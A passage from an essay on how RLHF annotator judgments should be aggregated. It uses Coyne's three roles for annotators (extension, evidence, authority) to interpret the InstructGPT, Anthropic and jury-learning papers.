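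On the epistemic view, cycles should also disappear as the number of voters grows, because each pairwise result becomes more likely to be correct. A cycle among 90,000 voters would suggest that the noise model is wrong, or that the voters were not all judging the same thing.

### What annotators are supposed to be doing

People who label data for AI systems face the same ambiguity. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why developers should give their judgments any weight, and distinguishes three roles.

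Annotators in the role Coyne calls *extension* apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. In the *evidence* role, they help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's opinion, such as what people find offensive. In the *authority* role, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system behaves, so their decisions count because of who they are, not because the decisions are likely to be correct.

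These roles largely correspond to the things a collective value could be. Treating judgments as evidence of a fact assumes that the fact exists independently of them, treating them as evidence of opinion means using them to estimate a statistic, and treating them as authoritative relies on a fair procedure. Extension is the exception, because its target isn't the annotators' collective view.

Each role calls for a different response when five people rate a text's harmfulness at 95, 92, 94, 20 and 19:

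| Role | What the disagreement suggests | What to do with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some annotators misjudged what the designers think | Ask the designers, and clarify the instructions |
| Evidence of a fact | Some annotators are wrong about the text | Estimate one answer, allowing for accuracy and shared mistakes |
| Evidence of opinion | The community may be divided | Keep the whole distribution |
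| Authority | The representatives disagree | Apply a rule that is fair to both sides |

A slip is noise in every role, since even a representative can click the wrong button. Disagreement that remains when everyone has answered as they intended counts differently depending on the role. It is error when the judgments serve as an extension or as evidence of a fact. When they serve as evidence of opinion, it is part of what the developer wants to know, and when they serve as authority, it is what the procedure has to settle.

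Coyne draws similar conclusions about checking the data. Agreement between annotators is a reasonable sign of quality if they are all aiming at one answer, but not if their role is to represent a diverse public. Test items with answers supplied by the designers have the same limit, and fit extension best.

Coyne distinguishes between aggregating annotators' answers into a single yes or no and into a scalar measure, such as the percentage who said yes. A yes or no is usually enough for extension, because the designers' preferences are fairly uniform. Their preferences could still differ, since three designers could hold Condorcet's three rankings. For community opinion, Coyne recommends the percentage, because the aim is to estimate how opinion is divided.

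Coyne thinks the jury theorem can justify a yes-or-no answer to a factual question, and that a percentage can mislead. Coyne is right about percentages, since 60 percent of annotators believing a statement does not make it 60 percent true. But a yes-or-no answer discards the margin, and a unanimous vote of independent annotators is much stronger evidence than a narrow majority. A developer would do better to convert the votes into a probability than to choose between a yes-or-no answer and a percentage.

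When a measure of group preference is used to give a decision authority, the choice of measure is a moral question. Majority rule is the default, and Coyne notes that it is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can expect to win others. A minority that loses every time has less reason to accept the results.

Coyne then uses these terms to interpret several papers on RLHF and related methods. Three of them, all from 2022, illustrate the three roles, but they are historical examples, not a guide to what developers do now.

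The clearest case of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, who stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. This filter makes sense for extension, because an annotator who departs from the researchers' view has failed at the task. But Coyne points out that the researchers asked for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs in their instructions without saying whose idea of these words to use. Some annotators may have followed company policy as they understood it, and others their own opinions.

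Coyne puts an Anthropic paper by Bai and colleagues under the category "evidence". The researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would work as well as a smaller dataset that had been checked more.

The idea of the wisdom of crowds applies only partly here. The average guess of an ox's weight can be accurate because everyone is estimating the same weight. If each worker chooses a meaning for "harmless", there is no particular reason to expect their differences to cancel. The data could instead be evidence of how the public uses these words, but then the workers would need to resemble the public. Bai and colleagues chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations.

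*Jury learning*, a method by Gordon and colleagues, is Coyne's main example of authority. It models each annotator in a dataset separately and lets the user decide which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so someone has to choose whose views to follow.

This is a question about authority, but it isn't obvious that the annotators have it. Coyne says they acquire it by being a random or representative sample of the public and because the designers agree to be bound by their judgments. A practitioner who picks the jury can pick one that will give the desired answer. The method could meet Coyne's conditions if someone else fixed the jury's composition in advance or drew the jury at random.

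Coyne thinks authority and extension can't be combined, because choosing annotators for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that would give the annotators authority. A company that filters its annotators this way and then presents the result as the public's decision also makes the public seem responsible for the system, when the company has kept nearly all the control.

Coyne proposes separating the questions and using a different process for each. Designers could decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Annotators could supply evidence about whether a medication dose is correct, and a representative sample could show what the community finds offensive. Coyne recommends authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won a disputed election, even when there is a fact of the matter, because the decision to answer or refuse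 affects the public.

This would at least tell annotators which question they are answering. A developer who trains a model on several signals would still have to combine them by deciding how much each one counts. Coyne acknowledges this and says the choice of weights is itself a question for one of the three roles. The designers could set the weights themselves, look for evidence about which are best, or let representatives of the public decide.
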